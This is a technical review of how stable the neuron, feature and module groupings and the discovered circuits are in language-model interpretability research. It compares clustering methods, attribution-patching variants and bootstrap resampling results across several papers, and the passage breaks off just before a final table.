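The silhouette score measures how well each item fits its group. Let d be the item's average distance to the other members of its group, and e its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

(e − d) / max(d, e).

A score near 1 means the item is far from every other group, a score near 0 means it is about midway between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores on the capitals dataset and two other measures for 64 groups. Size variation is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean. Opposed pairs are pairs of neurons in the same group that push every candidate token in opposite directions.

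| Method | Silhouette, 16 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups | Size variation | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| ADAG without normalisation | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, without normalisation | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on joined profiles | −0.06 | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on joined profiles | −0.08 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |
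| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | −0.17 | −0.18 | 7.12 | 22.5% |

The last three methods are baselines that join the two profiles into one vector before clustering, and ADAG scores higher than all three. Two variants have higher silhouette scores than ADAG, one slightly and the other clearly, but they produce very uneven groups and mix neurons with opposite effects. Arora and colleagues chose the version that did well on all three measures.

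Even so, 0.19 is low. A neuron with this score might have an average distance of 0.65 to its own group and 0.80 to the next nearest. At 16 groups, where the average score is 0.07, those distances might be 0.74 and 0.80. With margins this small, many neurons probably lie close to a boundary, and adding or removing a few prompts could move them across it. The average may also hide large differences between groups. Neurons that respond only to questions about Alaska could form a tight group, while neurons that suppress correct answers in general could be spread out with no natural gaps. The names that a language model gave to the groups are consistent with this. Seventeen of the 64 begin with "not", including "not[geography answers]", "not[capital answers]", "not[factual answers]" and "not[direct answers]". These four are hard to tell apart, and a different seed might well divide their neurons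 differently.

A group's name is a poor guide to its members. The paper prints two lists of names for the 64 numbered groups. Most pairs of names are similar, so the numbers probably refer to the same groups in both lists. But group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other, and group 8 is both "not[factual city answers]" and "not[Phoenix Arizona]". Someone comparing two runs by group name could therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in members.

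### What happens when groups are removed

On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues set the activations of the "Dallas Texas" group to zero, this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. The model still tended to name a capital, but less reliably the capital of Texas. Removing the "capital city first token" group made the model name the state instead of its capital, with "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Of the 25 groups with reported results on this prompt, 21 left "Austin" between 94% and 97%. Those 21 groups are a rough control, although they may differ in size from the groups with large effects.

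Removing the "capital city first token" group had the same effect on two other prompts. It made "California" the top answer instead of "Sacramento", and reduced "Atlanta" from around a third to almost nothing in favour of "Georgia". This is good evidence of functional stability across prompts, though all three prompts belong to the dataset that produced the groups. The groups for individual states are less uniform. Removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only about five points below its level after most other removals. Perhaps the model stores more of this fact outside its MLP neurons, or perhaps the clustering put some of the relevant neurons in other groups. In the second case, the size of each effect would depend partly on where the algorithm drew the group boundaries.

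In the addition dataset, removing or doubling any single group did not change the model's top answer to 18 + 24, which remained 42. This could be because some groups are redundant or because each mechanism is split among several of the 256 groups. In a separate experiment, changing the activity of certain groups strongly affected how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals analysis on Qwen3 32B, a larger model. They again found a broad group for capitals, groups for individual states and a group that suppresses state names. Removing "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, while removing most other groups left it above 99%. The same kinds of group seem to appear in both models, but this is based on the groups' names and effects, not on matching the neurons themselves.

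### Groups made by a language model

A simpler approach is to let a language model sort the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) does this for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. GPT-5 mini first describes each transcoder feature, based on five pieces of text that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It does not use the features' connections to each other or their positions in the prompt, both of which human annotators can use.

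The paper compared its automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model reads a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, then picks the one feature that belongs to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 83.1% for automatic groups of the 100 most influential features, and 22.1% for random groups. This test is biased toward the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of description that the test uses. In a second test, which uses pieces of text instead, the human and automatic groups scored almost the same, at 81.8% and 82.1%.

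Neither test provides much evidence about which features belong in a group. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on whole graphs but skipped the final pass, it placed an average of 250 features in 11.1 groups instead of 207.5 features in 8.3, yet the score on the first test only fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. High scores also do not guarantee an informative grouping. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, but a sample of these graphs scored 87% on the first test.

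The results are more encouraging for factual questions. On 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the pipeline found a group for the unstated state or country. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised that probability. The method can therefore find groups that play the same role in different prompts, even though the features in them differ between Texas and Alabama. However, the results depend on the choice of units. The pipeline put 60.2% of transcoder features into groups but only 21.6% of MLP neurons, and on a question about Burlington it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons.

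Patel and colleagues used five random seeds for each test question, but the seeds affect only the scoring. They did not group the same graph twice and compare the groups' members, nor did they count the features that human and automatic groups share.

### Do the same members return?

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) comes closest to measuring this. It also studies Gemma-2-2B, but groups the model's features with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short probe prompts related to the original prompt, and the rules classify each feature by the tokens on which it is most active. For example, one feature is most active on "is" in the original prompt. In the probes it is most active on several small words, always just before "capital", so the rules assign it to the supernode "Say (capital)".

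For the Dallas prompt, this method put 458 features into eight supernodes, while a person had put about 22 into five. Even if all 22 were among the 458, the Jaccard index would be only 0.05. Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states by suppressing the features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups, and each set of groups worked for some states where the other failed. It never worked with random features. Two selections with little overlap can therefore have similar effects, although the comparison is not fully independent because the automatic method chose the features to suppress in both cases.

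The paper also compares graphs for different questions of the same type. The table shows how much the features of two graphs overlap, and then what happened to the features that appeared in both.

| Type of question | Jaccard index | Same supernode | Reassigned to fit the new question | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.47 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Products | 0.36 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
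| Books | 0.31 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Paintings | 0.29 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of distinct features in two graphs that appear in both and stay in the same supernode. This share is about 36% for graphs about states and about 15% for graphs about books. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the high inconsistency for books comes partly from how their software matches literary names.

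Features can be reassigned to a different supernode without their group breaking up. When the question changed from Dallas to Oakland, 15 features moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". If they moved together, the group survived under a new name. The adjusted Rand index, computed on only the shared features, would show this because it ignores names, but the authors do not use it this way.

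It is also unclear how much rewording a question changes the groups. Each city, book, product or painting has five versions of the prompt, but the overlap for states comes from 1,225 pairs, which is the number of ways to pair 50 states, so the figures compare different states and do not isolate the effect of wording. Much of the overlap probably comes from words common to all the questions, such as "capital" and "state". For states, the Jaccard index is 0.54 in early layers, which mostly process the prompt, and 0.29 in late layers, which are closer to the answer. There is some evidence that rewording matters less, since features peaked on the same token in 85% to 98% of comparisons between versions.

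The rules are not very sensitive to their settings. Moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The rules have no random step, so a clustering seed cannot alter the groups. A new set of probe prompts could alter them, but Birardi and Paulo do not report trying one. Like Patel and colleagues, they used existing public transcoders, so neither team tested the effect of a new dictionary seed.

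For ADAG, Arora and colleagues do not report clustering with a second seed or on a subset of the prompts. They also do not compare group membership across values of k or pruning thresholds. The easiest test would be to change the seed, because k-means could run again on the saved similarities. Leaving out one state at a time would then show how much each group depends on particular prompts. If the low silhouette scores reflect arbitrary boundaries, the neurons in the four similarly named "not" groups should be among the most likely to change groups.

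## Dividing a whole model into functional modules

The communities and supernodes described so far contain the neurons or features that matter for particular predictions. Other researchers have tried to divide a whole model, so that most of its neurons, features or weights belong to some module. Each of their methods has a setting that controls how finely it divides the model. Nobody knows the right number of modules in advance, so it matters whether raising the number splits the old modules into parts or scatters their members across different modules.

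### Splitting and reshuffling

Suppose a method divides twelve neurons into two modules. Neurons 1 to 6 are most active on code, and neurons 7 to 12 on prose. The researcher then asks for four modules and gets one of these results:

- nested: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, {10, 11, 12};
- reshuffled: {1, 2, 7}, {3, 4, 8}, {5, 9, 10}, {6, 11, 12}.

The table compares each result with the original two modules. The best-match Jaccard index is the similarity between each module and its closest match in the other partition, averaged over all modules in both directions. The last column shows how many of the twelve pairs of neurons that share a small module also shared a large one.

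| Four modules | Best-match Jaccard | Adjusted Rand index | Pairs already together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0.50 | 0.42 | 12 of 12 |
| Reshuffled | 0.29 | −0.09 | 4 of 12 |

When modules of three nest perfectly inside modules of six, the Jaccard index is only 0.50, because each small module contains half the members of the large one. A middling score between a coarse and a fine partition is therefore not evidence of instability. A more informative measure is the percentage of pairs in the same small module that also share a large module. It is 100% for any nested partition, and would average 45% here if the small modules were random.

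Nesting is compatible with a stable hierarchy, in which a programming module might consist of a debugging part and a systems part. Reshuffling suggests that at least one partition has arbitrary boundaries, or that the neurons have several roles and each partition reflects a different one. Module names, like supernode names, are a poor guide to which neurons a module contains. Two of the three neurons in {1, 2, 7} come from the code module, as do two of the three in {3, 4, 8}, so both groups might well get code-related names. The code module would then seem to have split in two, even though neurons 5 and 6 had left it and two prose neurons had joined.

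### Ten, fifteen and twenty modules of neurons

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort a model's MLP neurons and a set of prompts into modules at the same time. They use three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. The prompts come from Infinity-Instruct, a large collection of instructions, and are balanced across categories such as mathematics, coding and translation. For each neuron and prompt, they average the size of the neuron's normalised activation over the prompt's tokens. Every neuron and every prompt goes into exactly one of K modules, so a module is a set of neurons together with the prompts on which they are most active.

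The method looks for the partition with the highest value of ξ × B. The first factor, ξ, is the mean activation over all neuron–prompt pairs that share a module. The second rewards modules of similar size:

B = K / Σ 1/(|U||S|),

where the sum runs over modules and |U| and |S| are the numbers of neurons and prompts in each. Without B, the best partition might consist of one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, such as k-means. It moves each neuron in turn to whichever module raises the score most, does the same for the prompts, and repeats until nothing moves. The result may depend on the starting partition.

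The authors divide Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 and 20 modules (K) and describe a "function hierarchy" across the results. A module named "Algorithmic Programming" at K = 10 is replaced by several at K = 20, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". "Writing" is replaced by modules for creative, formal and professional writing. The names are based on a language model's summaries of the prompts that activate each module most. The main text supports the hierarchy with these names and with plots of the neurons, but does not report how many neurons in the new modules came from the old one, so the new modules could be subdivisions of the old ones or different groupings of neurons.

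There is some reason to expect reshuffling between 10 and 15 modules, because nesting would lower B. Starting from ten equal modules, the most even nested partition would cut five in half and leave five whole. Its B would be a quarter lower than that of fifteen equal modules, so its mean activation would have to be a third higher to compensate. Going from 10 to 20 modules carries no such penalty, since halving every module keeps the sizes equal. The reported values of B fall by factors of 2.2 and 4.0 as K rises from 10 to 15 and 20, very close to the 2.25 and 4 expected for equal modules. The fifteen modules are therefore unlikely to be a clean subdivision of the ten in both neurons and prompts.

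Yu and colleagues also test whether the modules are informative by training a linear classifier to predict a prompt's category from each module's average activation. With 20 modules in the 3B model, the classifier is right 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% for modules from k-means. Yet the k-means partition scores less than a tenth as high on ξ × B, mostly because its modules are uneven. Two very different partitions can thus predict the category almost equally well, so accuracy is weak evidence that any particular neuron belongs in its assigned module. Repeating the algorithm from other starting partitions and counting pairs across values of K would be more direct checks, and both could use the saved activations.

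### NeuroCogMap's parcels of features

Unlike the work on Qwen, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far its groups keep the same members. The groups are made of SAE features and are called "parcels", a term borrowed from brain mapping. The main model is Gemma 2 2B, for which public SAEs supply 16,384 features in each of 26 layers. The data are questions and answers from benchmarks for 45 abilities, which the authors collected from the research literature. They record each feature's average activation on every sentence of the answers.

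Before clustering, the authors keep only the features that are active on more than 3% of sentences, and then only the half whose activity is most concentrated on particular sentences. They then use singular value decomposition (SVD) to compress each remaining feature's activity record, keeping a chosen share of the variance. An algorithm similar to k-means groups features with similar records into parcels, with a small penalty for adding a feature to a parcel whose features are mostly in distant layers.

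The authors tried 10 to 300 parcels in steps of ten and chose 270, which had the best combination of statistical fit, well-rated descriptions and little overlap between descriptions. The same procedure gave 240 for Llama-3.1-8B.

To test stability, Sun and colleagues repeated the clustering of Gemma 2 2B with every combination of four shares of variance (75%, 80%, 85% and 90%) and four iteration counts (30, 50, 70 and 100). These 16 settings give 120 pairs of partitions, which they compared using the best-match Jaccard index.

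| Partitions compared | Pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of variance, different iterations | 24 | 0.999 |
| 75% with 80%, 85% or 90% | 48 | 0.649 |
| 80% with 85% or 90% | 32 | 0.725 |
| 85% with 90% | 16 | 1.000 |
| All pairs | 120 | 0.786 |

The authors conclude that the parcels are robust, but the overall mean similarity of 0.786 overstates their agreement. The number of iterations makes almost no difference, and the partitions at 85% and 90% are practically identical, so the 16 settings produced only three distinct partitions, with similarities of 0.663, 0.642 and 0.725 between them. A third of the 120 pairs are between nearly identical partitions, and testing more iteration counts would have raised the mean further.

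The parcels used in the rest of the paper come from the 80% setting. Raising the share of variance kept to 85% gives a similarity of 0.725. For two parcels of equal size, this means sharing 84% of their members, which is substantial agreement, though the average could combine many parcels that hardly changed with some that broke up. The authors take the match between 85% and 90% as a sign that the partition settles down once enough variance is kept. If so, the 80% partition falls just short of that point. But a match this close is surprising, because extra dimensions should move at least a few borderline features. One possible explanation is that a limit on the number of dimensions applied to both settings.

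All 120 similarities were higher than those in control partitions, made by shuffling features between parcels while keeping parcel sizes fixed. With 270 parcels, this test is easy to pass, as it was for small groups of neurons.

The test varied only the share of variance and the number of iterations. The near-perfect agreement between iteration counts suggests that the runs also shared a starting point, since algorithms like k-means rarely agree so closely from different random starts when there are hundreds of groups. Changing the clustering seed could therefore have a larger effect than any change in the table. Trying 260 or 280 parcels would show whether features stay together when the number of parcels changes slightly. Other benchmarks and other SAEs on the same model are also untested.

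The authors compare parcels across models by function, not membership. Three people judged 100 pairs of parcels that the method had matched between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. By majority vote, they rated 53 pairs as having the same function, 24 as partly similar and 21 as different. The method had chosen these pairs for their similar descriptions, so the result mainly confirms that the matching worked. It doesn't show what share of all parcels have a counterpart.

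### Merging pieces of weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights of a model instead of its activations. They study a small four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Their method approximates each of its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

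W ≈ Σ uvᵀ.

Each subcomponent has a vector v, which determines the input direction it responds to, and a vector u, which determines the direction it adds to the output. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 matter at any one token.

A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates the causal importance of each one at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. Training tests this by removing random combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, as well as combinations chosen to change the output the most.

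One mechanism may involve several matrices, so the authors also provide a way to merge subcomponents into larger components. They base it on minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that takes the least information to write down. With k components, the cost is

Σ s(log₂ k + αr).

The sum runs over components, where s is the number of tokens at which a component is important and r is its number of subcomponents. A component counts as important at a token if any of its subcomponents is. At each of these tokens, log₂ k bits identify the component in the list and αr bits describe its contents. Merging two subcomponents that are usually important together saves bits, because one entry replaces two. But the description must then include both even when only one is needed.

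Take two subcomponents in a list of 1,024, each important at 100 tokens, with 80 tokens in common. Separately they cost 200 × (10 + α). Merged, they are important at 120 tokens and cost 120 × (10 + 2α), ignoring the tiny change in k. The merged version is cheaper if α is below 20. If they had only 50 tokens in common, α would have to be below 5. A larger α therefore demands more overlap before a merge and gives smaller components, much as a higher resolution does in the Leiden algorithm. In general, when two subcomponents are important equally often and a fraction c of those tokens coincide, merging pays if

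α < (c/(1 − c)) × (log₂ k)/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues offer this inequality as a guide to choosing α, but they do not report which value they used or how the components change with α.

At each step, the merging algorithm ranks all possible merges by cost and picks one at random, favouring those with lower cost. With the published setting, it picks the best merge 18% of the time and one of the best five 63% of the time. It continues until one component remains, then goes back to the step at which further merging stopped reducing the cost. The algorithm never undoes a merge, so within a single run the components at any step are always nested inside those at later steps. This nesting is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy in the model. A new clustering seed or a new α could produce a different sequence of merges, whose components need not nest with those of the first run.

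The rule also doesn't correct for chance. One pair of subcomponents in the second layer is important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so both must be important at 96.5% or more of tokens, whatever they do. The rule would favour merging them at almost any plausible α. Merging this pair would be reasonable, because the two work together to direct attention to recent tokens, but the rule would favour merging two unrelated subcomponents with the same frequencies just as strongly. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem in their neuron graph by using z-scores and setting aside the always-on neurons.

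### What the seed analysis compared

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition on the same language model with five random seeds, which is similar to changing a dictionary's seed. They matched each item in one run with the most similar item in another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Items compared | Similarity across seeds | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Input directions (v) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
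| Output directions (u) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Merged components | 0.32 | not given |

The similarities are well above their starting values but far from 1. The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the cosine similarity between two of these matrices is the product of the similarities between their corresponding vectors. Two subcomponents whose vectors both match at 0.53 therefore score only 0.28.

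The merged components do slightly better, at 0.32, but this figure compares their weights, not their members. Counting shared members would require matching the subcomponents first. Both the subcomponents and the merges can differ between runs, and the figure doesn't separate these effects. Repeating only the merging on one fixed decomposition would isolate the effect of the clustering seed.

The number of subcomponents in use is much more stable than their directions. Between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use when the authors varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount. They conclude that the method does not split features into ever narrower ones as capacity grows. As further support, they report that only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition have more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for a type of transcoder. However, a match requires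 a cosine above 0.5 between output directions, and the average best match between two seeds is only 0.48, so many subcomponents may have no match at all. The low figure therefore rules out widespread splitting into close copies, but features could still be reshuffled among subcomponents.

The authors are unsure how much agreement between seeds matters. They think there may be a range of decompositions equally faithful to the model's computation, with no single correct one, and they consider this faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. They rarely used the merging step, because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. The 0.32 figure therefore has little effect on their main findings, but it is evidence against treating the merged components as fixed parts of the model.

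### Grouping by activity or by effect

Yu and colleagues group units that are active on the same text, as do Sun and colleagues. The neuron communities and attribution graphs in earlier sections used attribution scores instead. Causal importance is closer to attribution because it also concerns effects on the output, though it comes from ablations rather than gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can respond strongly to an input while later layers suppress its effect. Grouping by activity would still put that subcomponent with the other units that respond, but grouping by effect should leave it out.

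Using activations removes some sources of instability, because the researcher doesn't have to choose an output to explain and the linear approximation behind attribution scores adds no error. But the groups may reflect the topic of the text more than the computation the model performs on it. Interventions are especially important for these groups because the clustering contains no information about effects. Sun and colleagues strengthened and suppressed selected parcels, which raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B refused harmful requests in one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%. They do not report repeating this with parcels from another clustering setting, which would have tested functional stability.

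Groups based on activity can also depend heavily on the text. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring networks in three models, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used independent component analysis, which treats the recorded activity as a mixture of statistically independent signals. The units that contribute most to a signal form a network, and a unit can belong to several. They extracted ten template networks from a pooled sample of news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. They then extracted networks from individual texts and counted those whose overlap with a template exceeded a Jaccard index of 0.2. For networks of equal size, this means sharing more than a third of their members.

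In the Qwen model, one template had between 55 and 73 matches in each of the four kinds of text. Another had 64 matches in code and none elsewhere, and a third template had no matches. In GPT-2, a smaller model, all ten templates recurred, while in ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three, no template had more than eight matches in any kind of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to recover them. A single short text may also give too noisy an estimate when a model has many more units. Extracting more networks from much longer texts would help distinguish these explanations. Neither is needed to explain the network found only in code, since a group that handles code would not be expected to appear in a news article.

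## Circuits rediscovered from different prompts

Researchers have tested the stability of circuits more directly than that of communities, supernodes or modules. They find a circuit using prompts that call for one behaviour, then change the prompts or the settings and search again. Because the model stays the same, any change in the circuit must come from the prompts or the method. It is harder to tell whether new prompts only add noise to the scores or lead the model to use different components.

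### Edge attribution patching

Most of these studies score edges with edge attribution patching (EAP). To measure an edge's effect exactly, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt but feeds the later of the two components it connects the value the edge would carry on a second, "corrupted" prompt. If the prompt is "The keys on the table", the corrupted prompt might be "The key on the table". The edge's effect is the resulting change in an output measure M, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and each needs its own run on every prompt.

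EAP applies the linear estimate of attribution patching to edges. An edge's score is (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, where a and a′ are the edge's values on the normal and corrupted prompts, respectively. The researcher averages each edge's scores over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at m points on the straight line between the two inputs and uses the average:

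(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂a.

This corrects the error in the earlier example, where the output rises with an activation up to 1 and is flat above that. If a patch lowers the activation from 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. The average gradient is 1/3, so the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is the exact effect.

EAP-IG can still give wrong scores if the activation doesn't change at a steady rate along the path. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives an example with two branches, where patching the first changes the output by 2/3 and patching the second changes it by 1. The first branch makes three fifths of its movement while the output is insensitive to it, but this stretch takes up only a third of the path. EAP-IG weights every part of the path equally, so it scores the first branch 11%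 higher than the second. The paper proposes conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, and proves that CEAP ranks branches correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches.

### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on three standard tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the latter's instruction-tuned version. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In the verb task, it chooses a verb form that agrees with a noun. In the year task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a number above 41.

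In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a single edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. These measurements contain no approximation error, so the model itself depends on the same edge more for some prompts than for others. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces both kinds of variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%, and reducing it to 5% takes 400 prompts. Errors of this size would rarely remove the strongest edges, but they can change whether an edge near the threshold is included in the circuit.

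To test whole circuits, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap resamples for each combination of model and task. Each resample is a set of prompts drawn at random, with replacement, from the original set and equal to it in size. About 37% of the original prompts are left out, and others appear more than once. The researchers also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts for every task except the verb task. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

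| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verbs | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
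| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The overall mean index is 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561 and 88% at 0.790. GPT-2 small's perfect score on the verb task is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a test of settings with the same method produced a circuit with only one edge for this model and task.

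### Why the bootstrap scores lowest

Surprisingly, the bootstrap gives the lowest agreement. A resample is less varied than a fresh dataset of the same size because it repeats some prompts and omits others. But two resamples also share about 40% of the original prompts, while two fresh datasets may share none. These two effects roughly cancel for average scores, so the averages from two resamples should differ by about as much as the averages from two fresh datasets of equal size. This is why statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. Repeats and omissions alone therefore shouldn't lower the index from 0.790 to 0.561.

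The gap is even wider on the five combinations that had all three tests, where the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the missing verb task doesn't explain it either.

The circuit errors suggest that the experiments started from different data. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the bootstrap circuits disagree with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. The error varies by only about five percentage points between resamples, so resampling cannot explain the difference. The original dataset may have contained harder prompts, or fewer of them. On the year task, the errors for this model are similar (21% and 24%), but the indices still differ, which a smaller original dataset could also explain. Bootstrapping one of the fresh datasets would show whether the starting data explain these differences. Until then, the results are weak evidence that resampling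 changes circuits more than paraphrasing does.

High errors also make the instability harder to interpret. In four of the eight combinations, the bootstrap circuits give a different answer from the model on more than 65% of prompts. These circuits would fail a sufficiency test, so changes in their membership are poor evidence about how the model produces its answers.

### Small circuits and changes of setting

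Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of settings. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the resulting circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. With so few edges, a small difference between circuits changes the Jaccard index a lot. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge share five of seven distinct edges, which gives an index of 0.71. If they differ in two, the index is 0.50.

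The paper highlights an index of 0.086 on the year task and describes the two circuits as almost disjoint. One circuit has 10 edges and the other has 28, so the index corresponds to three shared edges out of 35. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only 0.36. Sharing three of the smaller circuit's ten edges is still low agreement, but far above chance. Random circuits of these sizes in GPT-2 small would share 0.009 edges on average, and the average would be lower in Llama, which has more edges. The two circuits also have nearly the same error, at 20% and 19%.

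In a more extreme case, with the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, one setting gave 7 edges and another gave 448, with an index of 0.016. That value is possible only if the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one, so the index is low because the circuits differ in size.

Some of these settings also change what the experiment tests. One of the two circuits with an index of 0.086 came from replacing activations with their average over a dataset, and the other from replacing them with values from a corrupted prompt.

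The evidence that the scoring method matters is stronger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a rule for passing importance back through the layers. The comparison covered six tasks and five models, with circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

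### How much of the variation is estimation error?

Wu and colleagues tested whether a better estimator makes circuits more stable by comparing CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Pythia, another family of language models. They drew four subsets of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and analysed each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits agreed across subsets at least as well as EAP-IG's, and often better. Both methods used the same data, so the improvement must come from the scoring. CEAP's circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour, so the gain was mainly in structural stability.

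Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching in a different way. Let δ = a′ − a be the change that a patch makes. The ordinary estimate leaves out the curvature of M, and the largest missing term is

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. For example, if M = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 0, the gradient is 2 and the ordinary estimate is −2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction adds 1 and gives −1, the exact effect. In a real network the correction takes one extra backward pass per component. For large patches, the authors split the change into several steps and correct each one.

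They measured the error on the five attention heads or neurons with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well on some tasks, but most of the error remains on factual questions. In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single step made the estimate worse. To save computation, a researcher can correct only the components whose missing term is large compared with the original estimate. At the suggested threshold for Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, though most flagged components had smaller errors.

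These experiments measure accuracy, not stability. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by its exact effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching. A method that keeps the top 20 heads might therefore omit it from every resampled circuit, and the error would not appear as instability. The correction moves this head up to 12th. Repeating the bootstrap with the correction applied to edges would show how much it improves stability, but the correction could not remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects.

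### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the change in circuits under rephrasing to real differences in the model's processing. They took 1,000 prompts from each task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the verb task fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the other tasks they tested and in Pythia-160M.

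The paper examines one pair of prompts from the verb task in detail. The first is "The senators like to watch television shows and", with a corrupted version about one senator. The second is "The teachers the parent", whose corrupted version ends in "parents". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means they share about 164 edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 17 (712 × 754/32,491). The overlap is about ten times the chance level, but more than three quarters of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

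The authors then ran each prompt with the other prompt's circuit. All edges outside the circuit kept their values from the corrupted prompt. The table shows the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones.

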